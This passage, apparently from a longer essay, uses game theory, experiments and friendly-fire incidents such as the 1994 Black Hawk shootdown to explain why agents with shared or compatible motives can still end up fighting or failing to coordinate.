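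A difference in priors also tends to shrink as evidence accumulates. After enough safe launches, Ben would favour the next one, and so would Cal, because the evidence changes Cal's products in the same way. If Ben disliked rockets, no number of safe launches would make him favour another. Different priors can therefore make partners fight as if their motives differed, but the difference in priors may disappear if they can wait and learn, which a single irreversible launch doesn't allow.

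### When any one partner can act alone

If Ana could launch without Ben, she would not need to fight him for the controls. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Every member of a group wants to do good, and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Whether anyone takes the step is then likely to depend on the member who is most optimistic about it.

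Suppose a launch would be a mistake, and any of five well-meaning partners can launch alone. If each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that somebody launches is 41%. With ten partners it is 65%. The reverse problem arises if any partner can cancel a launch, because a good one then goes ahead only when nobody misjudges it. Partners who understand this may try to lock one another out of the controls, even though they all want the same thing.

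Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position lean towards conforming with the group, and they suggest several ways to do so. The partners can talk first and pool their evidence. They can also correct for the curse privately, as the players did in the dice game. Ana can reason that her decision to launch matters only if nobody else launches, and that the others' restraint suggests she may be too optimistic. Finally, they can defer to a procedure. If one partner chosen in advance decides for everyone, the chance of a bad launch falls to 10%. If they vote, three of the five must be wrong, so the chance falls to about 0.9%.

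The vote does so well only because the errors are independent. Five engineers trained by the same teacher may share a mistaken prior and all misjudge the launch. Ana and Ben cannot settle their disagreement by voting, because their votes would tie. Correcting for the curse may not help them either. Ana already knows that Ben thinks the launch is unwise, and if she attributes this to his prior, she has no reason to change her mind.

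### Agreements between people who expect different things

Different beliefs can also make an agreement easier to reach. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch considered several parties who build one machine to act for all of them. He asked how the machine should behave so that no alternative would be better for every party, judged by each party's own beliefs. He showed that the machine must adjust the weight it gives each party's wishes, multiplying the party's initial weight by the probability that the party's beliefs gave to what the machine has since observed. The party that predicts better gains influence, and each party likes these terms because it expects its own predictions to do well.

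Ana and Ben could use the same rule. Suppose they can run one more test, which a safe rocket passes 60% of the time and an unsafe one 40%. Ana puts the chance of a pass at 56% and Ben puts it at 46%. They begin with equal weights, so Ana's weight rises to 55% after a pass and falls to 45% after a failure.

| | Ana's value for a launch | Ben's value for a launch | Weighted value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
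| The rocket passes | +71 | −22 | +29 | Launch |
| The rocket fails | +45 | −56 | −10 | No launch |

Whatever the test result, Ana still wants to launch and Ben still wants to cancel. But before the test, the agreement is worth +40 to Ana and −10 to Ben, 10 more for each than the coin toss. Because their motives are identical, they act like one person who starts with the average of their priors, 0.55, and updates it on the test result.

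They still have to keep the agreement. If the rocket fails the test, Ana can accept 0 or start a fight she now values at about +13. Critch's parties leave the decision to the machine, so the agreement holds as long as none of them can take back control after seeing the result.

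## A householder and a burglar who would both rather leave

Ana and Ben knew that they both wanted a safe launch. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) imagines two people who cannot tell that they both want peace. A householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would prefer to leave quietly, and the householder would be glad to let him. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first. He may also think that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Each could fire in self-defence at a man who was "only trying to preclude being shot in self-defense".

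Suppose the two men score the outcomes as follows.

| | The burglar holds fire | The burglar shoots |
|---|---|---|
| The householder holds fire | Householder 4, burglar 4 | Householder 0, burglar 3 |
| The householder shoots | Householder 3, burglar 0 | Householder 1, burglar 1 |

If the householder thinks the burglar will hold fire with probability p, holding fire is worth 4p to him and shooting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. He does better by holding fire only if p is above 50%, and the same is true for the burglar.

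The householder and the burglar have compatible motives, since both prefer a quiet exit to any other outcome. But their motives are not identical, because if only one of them is going to shoot, each wants to be the one who does.

Schelling saw the same problem among partners. If each of two partners might run off with the firm's money, and each suspects that the other suspects him, either may take it first. When the police close in on a gang, its members may kill those they expect to inform, and those in danger may inform to save themselves.

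### How a little doubt spreads

Schelling asked whether this kind of fear could keep growing between two rational people as each responded to the other's fear. At first he found that it could not, and that the danger either stays at its original level or becomes a certainty. Suppose both men know there is a 10% chance that the other will shoot no matter what. Holding fire is worth 3.6 and shooting 2.8. Each can see that the other has the same reason to hold fire, so neither has anything to fear beyond the original 10%. If the burglar alone had a 60% chance of shooting no matter what, the householder would shoot, and the burglar, knowing this, would shoot too.

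This result assumes that two people will choose peace if both can see that it is best for them, and that they act on calculation rather than nerves. If they are nervous, each man's fear makes him more likely to shoot, which frightens the other more. Schelling found that warning systems can create a similar spiral between rational countries. A country that fears attack may set its radar to react to weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber and strike by accident. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same.

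Doubt can also spread among calm people if they do not know how much confidence the other person needs before he holds fire. Suppose someone gives a score of 3.75 instead of 3 to the outcome in which he shoots and the other man holds fire. He must then be 80% confident that the other man will hold fire before he does the same. If he scores that outcome at 4, he must be certain, and if he scores it any higher, he always shoots. Suppose also that 10% of people always shoot, and that the confidence the rest need is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Everyone knows these figures but not which kind of person he is facing.

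At most 90% of people will hold fire. But a fifth of the people who do not always shoot need more than 90% confidence that the other person will hold fire, so they shoot too, which leaves 72%. Anyone who needs more than 72% confidence then has reason to shoot, which leaves 40%. Since everyone needs at least 50% confidence, everyone shoots. The same collapse happens if only 1% always shoot. The share holding fire falls from 99% to 97%, 93%, 85%, 70%, 40% and then 0%.

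Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked out exactly when this happens in an arms race. Each country privately knows its own cost of arming, c. It loses d if it stays unarmed while its rival arms, and it gains a little if it alone arms. F(c) is the share of countries whose cost is c or less. An arms race is certain if, for every possible cost,

F(c) × d ≥ c

If a country expects every country with lower costs to arm, its expected loss from staying unarmed must be at least as large as its own cost of arming, whatever that cost is. This condition holds when costs are spread evenly, provided that every country would rather arm than face an armed rival without weapons.

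The spread stops if there is a gap in the levels of confidence people need. If nobody except the 10% needed more than 80% confidence, the other 90% would all hold fire. The spread can also stop if one side's preferences are common knowledge. If everyone knew that this householder needed only 50% confidence, 90% of burglars could safely hold fire, and so could he. The spread also depends on people following several steps of reasoning and expecting others to do the same, which makes it less plausible when the first doubt is tiny.

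### Guns, navies and padlocks

The two men's scores have the same order as those in the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters keep to their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Jervis (1978) used the story in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain why states that would all be content with the status quo may still arm against each other.

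States also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder who bars his windows alarms only burglars, but few military measures are so harmless. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as a weapon of attack.

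Fear can even keep people from considering the peaceful option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum recommends building one after comparing what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but it doesn't mention the case where neither does.

Jervis thought that fear of being exploited was the main cause of the dilemma, so protection can help both sides. If the householder wore a vest that raised his score for being shot from 0 to 0.5, he would need only 33% confidence to hold fire, and the burglar would have less to fear from him. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait to see what other powers intended, while Austria, with strong neighbours on several sides, felt it had to interfere early. But protection that comes from being stronger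 than everyone else may make others more alarmed.

People can also make themselves safer by limiting what they can do to others. Schelling's example is two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on the firm's vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

### Whether words or actions can restore trust

The burglar could say that he means no harm, but so could a burglar who intended to shoot. Baliga and Sjöström still found that talk could cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero if countries that always arm are rare enough.

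In their solution, each country calls itself a dove or a hawk before deciding whether to arm. Countries that find weapons expensive say "dove" and mean it. Those that always arm also say "dove", hoping that their rivals will stay unarmed. The countries in between find weapons fairly cheap and mainly fear being caught without them. They say "hawk" so that they can predict what their rival will do. Two hawks both stay unarmed, while a hawk and a dove both arm. Once these countries have identified themselves, they leave a gap in the range of costs among the doves, and the fear stops spreading.

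This would be little use to the burglar. Even a man who must be nearly certain before he holds fire rates a gunfight 1 and a quiet exit 4, so he has little reason to call himself a hawk and start gunfights with doves. Baliga and Sjöström accept that their result does not apply to decisions to start a war when striking first brings a large advantage. Talk by outsiders can also do harm. In *Mutual Fear and Conflict*, Baliga (2023) describes how a hawkish extremist who knows his own leader's intentions can provoke a rival country and leave both leaders worse off.

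The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that actions could succeed where words fail. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested his model in a laboratory. In each of two rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate. In the second round, a benign player earns $1 if both cooperate, 67 cents for exploiting a partner who cooperates, 33 cents if both defect, and nothing if exploited. A hostile player earns $1 for exploiting a partner and 67 cents if both cooperate. Neither player knows whether the other is benign or hostile.

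Suppose a third of players are benign and both rounds have the same stakes. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up 33 cents, whatever his partner does. He may then be able to exploit a benign partner in the second round, which pays 67 cents more than mutual defection. Only a third of his partners are benign, so he gains 22 cents on average by pretending, and he does better to defect at once. A benign player who cooperates in the first round gives up only 11 cents on average and can also expect to gain 22. So only benign players cooperate in the first round, and they can trust each other in the second.

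The first stakes must be large enough to tempt hostile players and small enough for benign ones to risk. If the share of benign players is t, and t is below a half, the first stakes must be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times the second stakes. That range is two thirds to twice the second stakes when a third of players are benign, and 20% to 25% when a tenth are. Kydd was right that a suitable test always exists, but it becomes harder to find as trust falls.

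Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, mostly undergraduates. They varied the chance that a player was benign from a third to two thirds, and varied the first stakes from a fifth of the second stakes to twice the second stakes. Medium stakes worked best, as Kydd's argument implies. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated first were benign, compared with nearly 85% at the highest, but fewer benign players risked cooperating when the stakes were highest.

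Benign players still cooperated much less often than they should have. Even when two thirds of players were benign, at most 54% of benign pairs cooperated in the second round. When a third were benign, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate at medium stakes. Benign players defected first 43.4% of the time in conditions where cooperating would have earned them more on average. Dislike of risk may explain some of this, but those who defected also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

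Other experiments also point to fear rather than malice. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, let players wipe out an opponent's earnings and remove the opponent's power to do the same to them. Players showed no pure nastiness, but they strongly feared it from their opponents. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, found that many people attacked first even though neither side could gain by attacking.

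### When a peaceful act looks hostile

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an opponent wants or is able to do. Misperception is an imperfect view of what the opponent has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the opponent has seen, or how far the opponent trusts you. If the burglar starts to lower his gun and the householder thinks he is taking aim, the householder has misperceived him. If the householder then raises his own gun, and the burglar does not realise what the householder thought he saw, the burglar has misunderstood the householder.

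In the model, players meet repeatedly, take turns moving first, and care only about the current round. With the burglar's scores, an aggressive opening always leads to a fight, which scores 1. A peaceful opening scores nearly 4 if the other player is peaceful and notices it, so it is worth trying unless the other player is more than about 75% likely to be hostile.

Suppose two peaceful players, Ana and Ben, each believe that there is a 10% chance the other is hostile and that players misread 1% of peaceful moves as attacks. Ana opens peacefully and Ben misreads her. In 1,000 openings, he expects about 100 attacks by hostile players and only 9 peaceful moves that look like attacks, so he becomes 92% sure that she is hostile, and he attacks on his turn. Ana allows for the possibility that he misread her, but she still becomes 85% sure that he is hostile and attacks when her turn comes. They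 then fight in every round.

If Ana could have seen that Ben had misread her, she would have had an innocent explanation for his attack. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that peaceful players who can see how their moves are read eventually settle into peace. More frequent mistakes could also have kept this pair out of the trap. If players misread 5% of peaceful moves, an apparent attack is weaker evidence. It raises Ben's suspicion only to 69%, so he would still open peacefully on his turn. The trap might not be permanent if the players cared about future rounds, because either might then risk a peaceful move to learn more about the other.

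### Two loyal guards

Now suppose both men are guards the owner has hired to protect the house. Both are loyal and want only to keep it safe, so their motives are identical, but each suspects that thieves have bribed the other. Each knows who the other is and is unsure only of his motives. A bribed guard always shoots. The loyal guards score the outcome at 4 if two loyal guards are left standing, 3 if one is, 1 if both men are shot, and 0 if a bribed guard is left alone in the house.

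A loyal guard no longer has a reason to shoot just because the other guard may be afraid of him. If the other guard is loyal but panics and fires, the first would rather be the only one hit, which he scores at 3, than have a gunfight, which he scores at 1, because the house would still have a guard. As long as each thinks it less than 50% likely that the other has taken a bribe, both should hold fire, whatever they believe about each other's suspicions.

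But they can still fight if the suspicion is strong enough. Suppose thieves have bribed 70% of the guards in the city, and both men know it. If loyal guards generally hold fire, shooting is worth 1.6 and holding fire 1.2. If loyal guards generally shoot, shooting is worth 1 and holding fire 0.9. Shooting is better either way, so two loyal guards who meet will shoot each other, even though they have the same motive and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

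Neither could prevent this by saying he was loyal, and a guard cannot let others inspect his mind, as some AI systems might. But each could have tested the other earlier by leaving him alone with some petty cash, enough to tempt a thief but little enough that the owner could afford to lose it.

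## American jets that shot down American helicopters

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force pilots mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them both down, killing all 26 people aboard. Unlike the two loyal guards, who knew who they were facing and doubted only each other's motives, the pilots had no doubts about the loyalty of American helicopter crews.

The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser over northern Iraq. They and the two F-15 jets belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a multinational effort to protect the Kurds, partly by enforcing a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed the Air Force's investigation. Its report, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), traces what each crew knew.

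| | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | Two slow, unidentified aircraft were in the zone | Friendly helicopters were already there |
| Controllers in a radar plane | The Black Hawks had taken off and were heading east into the zone | The jets were about to fire |
| Black Hawk crews | Who they were and where they were going | What the jets and the radar plane were saying, because they were on another radio frequency |

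### Every check failed

Fighters had to search the zone before any other aircraft entered it, and the day's schedule gave no flight times for the helicopters, so the F-15 pilots had reason to think no friendly aircraft were ahead of them. They twice reported unknown aircraft to the radar plane, whose crew did not mention the Black Hawks, even though the plane had begun to pick up friendly identification signals from them about seven minutes before the shootdown. According to a *New York Times* report reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1994 — April 14, Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks*, some of the controllers knew that the helicopters were American.

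The jets could also send a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The Black Hawks were using a code meant for outside the zone, and the head of the Air Force's investigation board blamed this for one of the missing answers. GAO disagreed, because with the settings the pilots described, some of their attempts should have shown an answer no matter which code the helicopters used. In a separate, more secure mode, the lead pilot did get a friendly answer, but it lasted only about a second and he thought it was a glitch. Neither the board nor GAO could explain why he got nothing more.

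The pilots could then identify the helicopters only by sight. The leader looked at them for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three, and both were probably too far away and flying too fast to see any markings. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on their wings, where Iraq's Hind helicopters carried weapons. The leader asked his wingman to confirm that they were Hinds, and the wingman answered "Tally two". The board thought the leader could reasonably take this as a yes, but the wingman said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot then fired one missile.

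The board described a chain of errors that began with unclear orders from the operation's headquarters and ended with the two pilots. GAO broadly accepted this but thought the board had left out an important fact, that the pilots should have reported the unknown aircraft to an officer on the radar plane who had the authority to stop them. That officer overheard the interception but testified that he did not expect the jets to fire so soon. One official involved in the later inquiries counted more than 130 separate mistakes. The only officer court-martialed, who had supervised the controllers, was acquitted.

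Scott Snook, an army officer and organisational researcher who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, looked for an explanation that did not depend on unusual carelessness. In *Friendly Fire*, he blames "practical drift", in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. For example, other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept using the identification code for outside the zone after they had entered it, and that no one had ever told them this was wrong. Snook also argues that having many people watch for the same danger can be less of a safeguard than it seems, because each can leave it to the others to act.

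The pilots' motives may not have been quite the same as everyone else's. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous shootdown, and two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. The operation's commander thought that rivalry had made the F-15 pilots hurry. If so, each pilot wanted a victory of his own as well as a safe zone, a symmetric motive like that of the two kings. But neither pilot wanted to shoot down Americans, so the rivalry can explain only why they settled for so little evidence.

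### Why a careful crew can still be wrong

Suppose that 30% of the unidentified aircraft a crew meets are hostile, and that an alarming reading appears for 90% of hostile aircraft and 9% of friendly ones. Out of 1,000 unidentified aircraft, 300 are hostile and 700 are friendly, so the reading appears for 270 hostile aircraft and 63 friendly ones. The chance that an aircraft with this reading is hostile is therefore 270 in 333, or 81%. A crew that fires whenever it gets this reading will fire on a friendly aircraft about one time in five.

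It may still be right to fire. Suppose letting an enemy through does everyone 10 units of harm and shooting a friend does 30. The expected harm is then about 5.7 from firing and about 8.1 from holding fire. Holding fire is better only if shooting a friend is more than 4.3 times as bad as letting an enemy through. If the crews of the friendly aircraft had the same motives and knew the same odds, they would have approved the rule for when to fire, even though some of them were killed under it.

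The answer depends heavily on what share of unidentified aircraft are hostile to begin with. If only 3% are, the same reading means a 24% chance of an enemy. The F-15 pilots, who thought they were the first to enter the zone, had reason to start with an estimate well above 30%. A controller who knew where the Black Hawks were would have started much lower. Unlike the duellists, the pilots and the controller could disagree even with shared priors, because they had seen different things.

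A second, independent reading of the same strength would raise the chance of an enemy from 81% to 98%. The lead pilot presumably wanted such a reading when he asked his wingman to confirm. But a wingman who trusts his leader's judgment adds no evidence, so the chance stays at 81% however sure the two of them feel.

### When a computer makes the identification

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, some of the false readings came from software. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them automatically. On 23 March, a Patriot unit in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the system's criteria for recognising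 such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that had been mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

The American crews in 1994 had looked at the helicopters themselves, but a Patriot crew sees a symbol on a screen and has little way of telling how close the computer came to assigning a different one. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriots had operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software.

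The task force also noted that few of the objects the Patriots detected were hostile. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With some 60 units watching the sky, there may have been millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. If there were one million, an error rate of one in 500,000 would produce two false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a fifth of all alarms would be false.

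### The cruiser and the returning jets

The best-documented recent case happened over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The cruiser launched two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Nobody was seriously hurt.

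The cruiser's crew had taken the first jet for a Houthi missile. Their identification system was faulty, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the operators had just come on shift and did not know about the fault. The data link that shares the positions of ships and aircraft had also been down for about three hours that evening. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. This belief misled them in the same way as the F-15 pilots' belief that they were first into the zone. A crew that believes no friendly aircraft are in the air will take any aircraft for an enemy and treat a missing friendly signal as confirmation.

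The Navy's investigation found that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and that other people could also have prevented it. But the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, so its crew had little practice in piecing that information together with the rest of the group. After someone in the air radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

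Such incidents continued in 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. In March, three American F-15s went down over Kuwait. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a report that a Kuwaiti pilot had fired on them by mistake. All crew members survived. On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. The US military's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* said that near misses had been common there because jets have to fly close to the drones and missiles they are trying to stop.

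### What a message is worth

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied agents who have one utility function between them but different information. Each member i of a team observes something, y_i, and follows a rule, d_i, that turns the observation into an action. The problem is to find the set of rules with the highest expected utility:

maximise E[u(d₁(y₁), …, dₙ(yₙ), s)]

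Here s is the true state of the world and u is the motive they all share. The value of a message is how much it raises the team's expected utility when everyone uses it as well as possible. A message is worth sending if this gain is greater than the utility lost by sending it. The theory covers any agents that share a goal but have different information, including AI agents that each have half the facts.

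In the earlier example, 81 of every 100 alarming readings come from enemies and 19 from friends. A controller knows which are which, but one in ten of the controller's messages gets lost. The controller could send messages only to warn the crew about friends, or only to confirm enemies, and the crew has to decide what silence means.

| The controller speaks | The crew takes silence to mean | Total cost |
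|---|---|---|
| Never | Fire | 570 |
| Only to warn about friends | Fire | 57 |
| Only to confirm enemies | Hold fire | 81 |
| Only to confirm enemies | Fire | 570 |

Warnings save 513 over the 100 readings, or about 5 per reading. Confirmations work nearly as well. But if the controller confirms enemies while the crew listens for warnings, the crew fires at everyone and the controller makes no difference.

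Something like this seems to have happened in 1994. The board thought the pilots had reason to believe that the officer with the power to stop them was listening, so they may have taken his silence as consent. He said he had expected them to announce their intentions or ask for guidance. The officer and the pilots wanted the same result, and either could have spoken. Asking would also have risked very little. An officer on the ground that day calculated that the jets could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone.

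### When no number of messages is enough

One warning would have saved the Black Hawks, because only the jets had to change what they were doing. Preventing such an accident is harder when two agents have to change together. If an air force switches to new identification codes at midnight, an aircraft that misses the order may be in more danger than if the codes had stayed the same.

Computer scientists call the general difficulty the coordinated attack problem. Two armies are camped on hills on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will be destroyed if it attacks alone. Their generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

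If the first general sends the message "Attack at dawn", the two generals are in the same position as Ana and Ben with their text messages. No matter how many replies get through, whoever sent the last one does not know that it arrived, so the generals never have common knowledge of the plan.

No cleverer plan can avoid this if the generals insist on never attacking alone. Suppose some plan works, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages after which both generals attack. The general who sent the last of these messages cannot tell whether it arrived, so he will attack either way. The other general must then attack even if it did not arrive, or the sender would be alone. The plan therefore works with one message fewer, which contradicts the claim that this was the smallest number. The only exception is a plan in which both attack without any messages, and so without having agreed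 on anything.

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that generals may still fail to attack together even if they accept a small risk, as real generals would. In a version of his electronic mail game, there is a 30% chance that the enemy is vulnerable, and only Ana can see whether it is. If it is, her computer automatically sends Ben a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent. A player gains 10 from a joint attack on a vulnerable enemy, loses 20 by attacking alone or attacking an enemy that is not vulnerable, and gets 0 by staying put.

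1. If the enemy is not vulnerable, Ana does not attack.
2. If Ben hears nothing, the enemy is probably not vulnerable (a 96% chance), so he does not attack either.
3. Suppose the enemy is vulnerable but Ana gets no confirmation. Either her message was lost, which had a 10% chance of happening, or it arrived and Ben's reply was lost, which had a 9% chance. So it is 53% likely that Ben heard nothing and will stay put. Even if he would attack in the other case, attacking is worth 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 20, or about −5.8, to Ana. She stays put.
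4. Suppose Ben gets Ana's first message but nothing after his reply. By the same arithmetic, it is 53% likely that Ana got no confirmation and will stay put. So Ben stays put too.

The same reasoning applies to every further message. Even if 20 messages get through, so that both players know the enemy is vulnerable, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, neither attacks. Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that real players would behave like this.

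Ana and Ben can avoid this in several ways. They can turn off the automatic confirmations, since each one gave somebody a new reason to hesitate. If Ana sends a single message and attacks, and Ben attacks when he gets it, her expected payoff from attacking a vulnerable enemy is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and Ben knows that she is attacking too. Ana could also send the message several times at once. The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that people often don't need common knowledge. It is often enough that everyone thinks a thing very likely, thinks it very likely that everyone else does, and so on. People may also stop after a step or two of reasoning, which in this game makes them better off.

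Identical motives help as well. In Rubinstein's game, a player who stays put while the other attacks loses nothing. Suppose instead that both players lose 20 whenever either attacks alone. If Ben plans to attack on receiving one message, an unconfirmed Ana still expects −5.8 from attacking. But she now expects 0.47 × (−20), or about −9.5, from staying put, because there is a 0.47 chance that Ben got her message and is attacking without her. So she attacks, and Ben attacks too because he knows that she will.

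Agents with identical motives therefore still face the generals' problem, since they can never be certain of attacking together. They need not fall into Rubinstein's chain of hesitation, but they can still fail to attack if each expects the other to stay put.

### A deliberate attack on the wrong target

This was still fighting, even though nobody wanted to hurt an ally, because the pilots fired deliberately. They chased the helicopters, looked at them, discussed them and aimed. Philosophers such as Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Oedipus meant to kill the stranger at the crossroads but did not mean to kill his father, although they were the same man. Similarly, the lead pilot meant to shoot down the helicopters in front of him, which he took to be Iraqi, but did not mean to shoot down American helicopters.

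The Black Hawks never fired back, but an incident on 24 March 2003, the day after the Tornado was lost, came closer to a two-sided fight. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, thinking the radar was an enemy's, fired a missile that damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. For a few moments, each side treated the other as an enemy, and the pilot was defending himself against a real threat from people who would have been horrified to hit him.

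These cases meet the definition of a fight, because the agents harmed one another when holding fire would have been better for both. Unlike the war over Milan, they would have ended if the agents had known whom they were attacking. The F-15 pilots did not know who was in the helicopters, whereas Francis already knew that he was fighting Charles.

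## Two utilitarians with two buttons, and Wikipedia's bots

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagined two agents called Whiff and Poof. Unlike the F-15 pilots, each knows everything about the situation except what the other is about to do. Both are act-utilitarians, meaning each tries to do whatever will have the best consequences for everyone. Each has a button that he can push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The table shows how good the world will be for each combination of choices.

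| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability q, the expected value of pushing is 10q and that of not pushing is 6(1 − q). He does better by pushing only if q is above 37.5%, and the same is true for Poof. If each thinks the other is less likely than that to push, neither pushes, and they get 6 when they could have had 10.

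Neither made a mistake, even in hindsight. Poof did not push, so Whiff would have reduced the result from 6 to 0 by pushing. Act-utilitarianism requires each agent to choose the best act in his circumstances, which include what the other agent does, and both did so. Regan concludes that agents who obey the theory perfectly can always reach the best joint result, but that their obedience does not guarantee it.

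They can also score 0, if Whiff is confident enough to push and Poof is not. Each then acts correctly given his expectations, but afterwards each can see that the opposite choice would have scored more. As with Ana and Ben's umbrellas, this can happen even if their expectations are accurate. If each pushes 37.5% of the time and both know it, they score 0 in 47% of cases and average 3.75, which is less than they would score if neither ever pushed.

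### Why it is not enough that pushing is obvious

Under act utilitarianism, Whiff should push if Poof pushes and hold back if Poof holds back. The same goes for Poof, so the principle allows them either to both push or to both hold back. Most people would say that they should obviously both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued similarly that rational, well-meaning people who know they are on the same side will choose the actions that lead to the highest total. Regan replied that Mackie's argument never uses the act-utilitarian principle.

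Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so perhaps whatever is right for one must be right for the other, and both pushing is better than neither pushing. This resembles the argument that exact copies should cooperate. Regan tests it on a different pair of buttons, which produce 3 if both agents push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Here, acting alike gets them at most 3, while acting differently would get them 4. If they decide by tossing identically weighted coins, the best they can average is 3.2, when each pushes 80% of the time.

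Whiff might instead treat Poof as equally likely to push or not, since he has no information either way. In the original game, pushing would then have an expected value of 5 and holding back 3, so both would push. But this depends on the numbers. Suppose the outcome were worth 5 instead of 0 when Whiff alone pushed. By the same reasoning, Whiff would push (7.5 against 3) and Poof would hold back (5.5 against 5). They would get 5, less than if both had pushed or both had held back.

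Regan doubts that even an agreement would be enough. If Whiff and Poof agree to push, each should keep the agreement if the other will and break it otherwise. So both could break it and still satisfy act-utilitarianism. An agreement would help if it made each expect the other to push, but Regan thinks nobody has shown that it must create that expectation.

This seems too sceptical about people who share a language. As in Ana and Ben's phone call, neither has a reason to lie, so Poof can take Whiff's word that he will push. Poof only has to be more than 37.5% confident that Whiff will. Regan is more convincing when he points out that people often cannot confer, or would gain too little from it to justify the trouble. He thinks the same problem arises in voting, paying taxes and saving resources during a shortage.

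### Three ways to reach 10

Regan proposed a theory he called co-operative utilitarianism. Each agent first finds out who else is willing and able to co-operate, then does his part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If Whiff and Poof recognise each other as co-operators, both push. If Poof has fallen asleep, Whiff is the only co-operator, so he leaves his button alone and the score is 6. Regan proved that a theory that specifies only which act to do cannot guarantee that its followers, however many there are, will achieve the best joint result. His own theory avoids this limit by also specifying how to decide.

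The philosopher Jonathan Harrison had dismissed an earlier version of this idea as circular or self-contradictory, since Whiff and Poof each seem to count as a co-operator only after recognising the other as one. Regan spends his most difficult chapters arguing that this circularity is harmless. He admits that the procedure itself may have consequences that his test of a good theory leaves out, but he thinks this matters little.

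A more practical difficulty is that Whiff cannot learn whether Poof is co-operating just by sharing his motives. If he has no other way to tell, he has to estimate the chance, and his choice again depends on whether it is above 37.5%.

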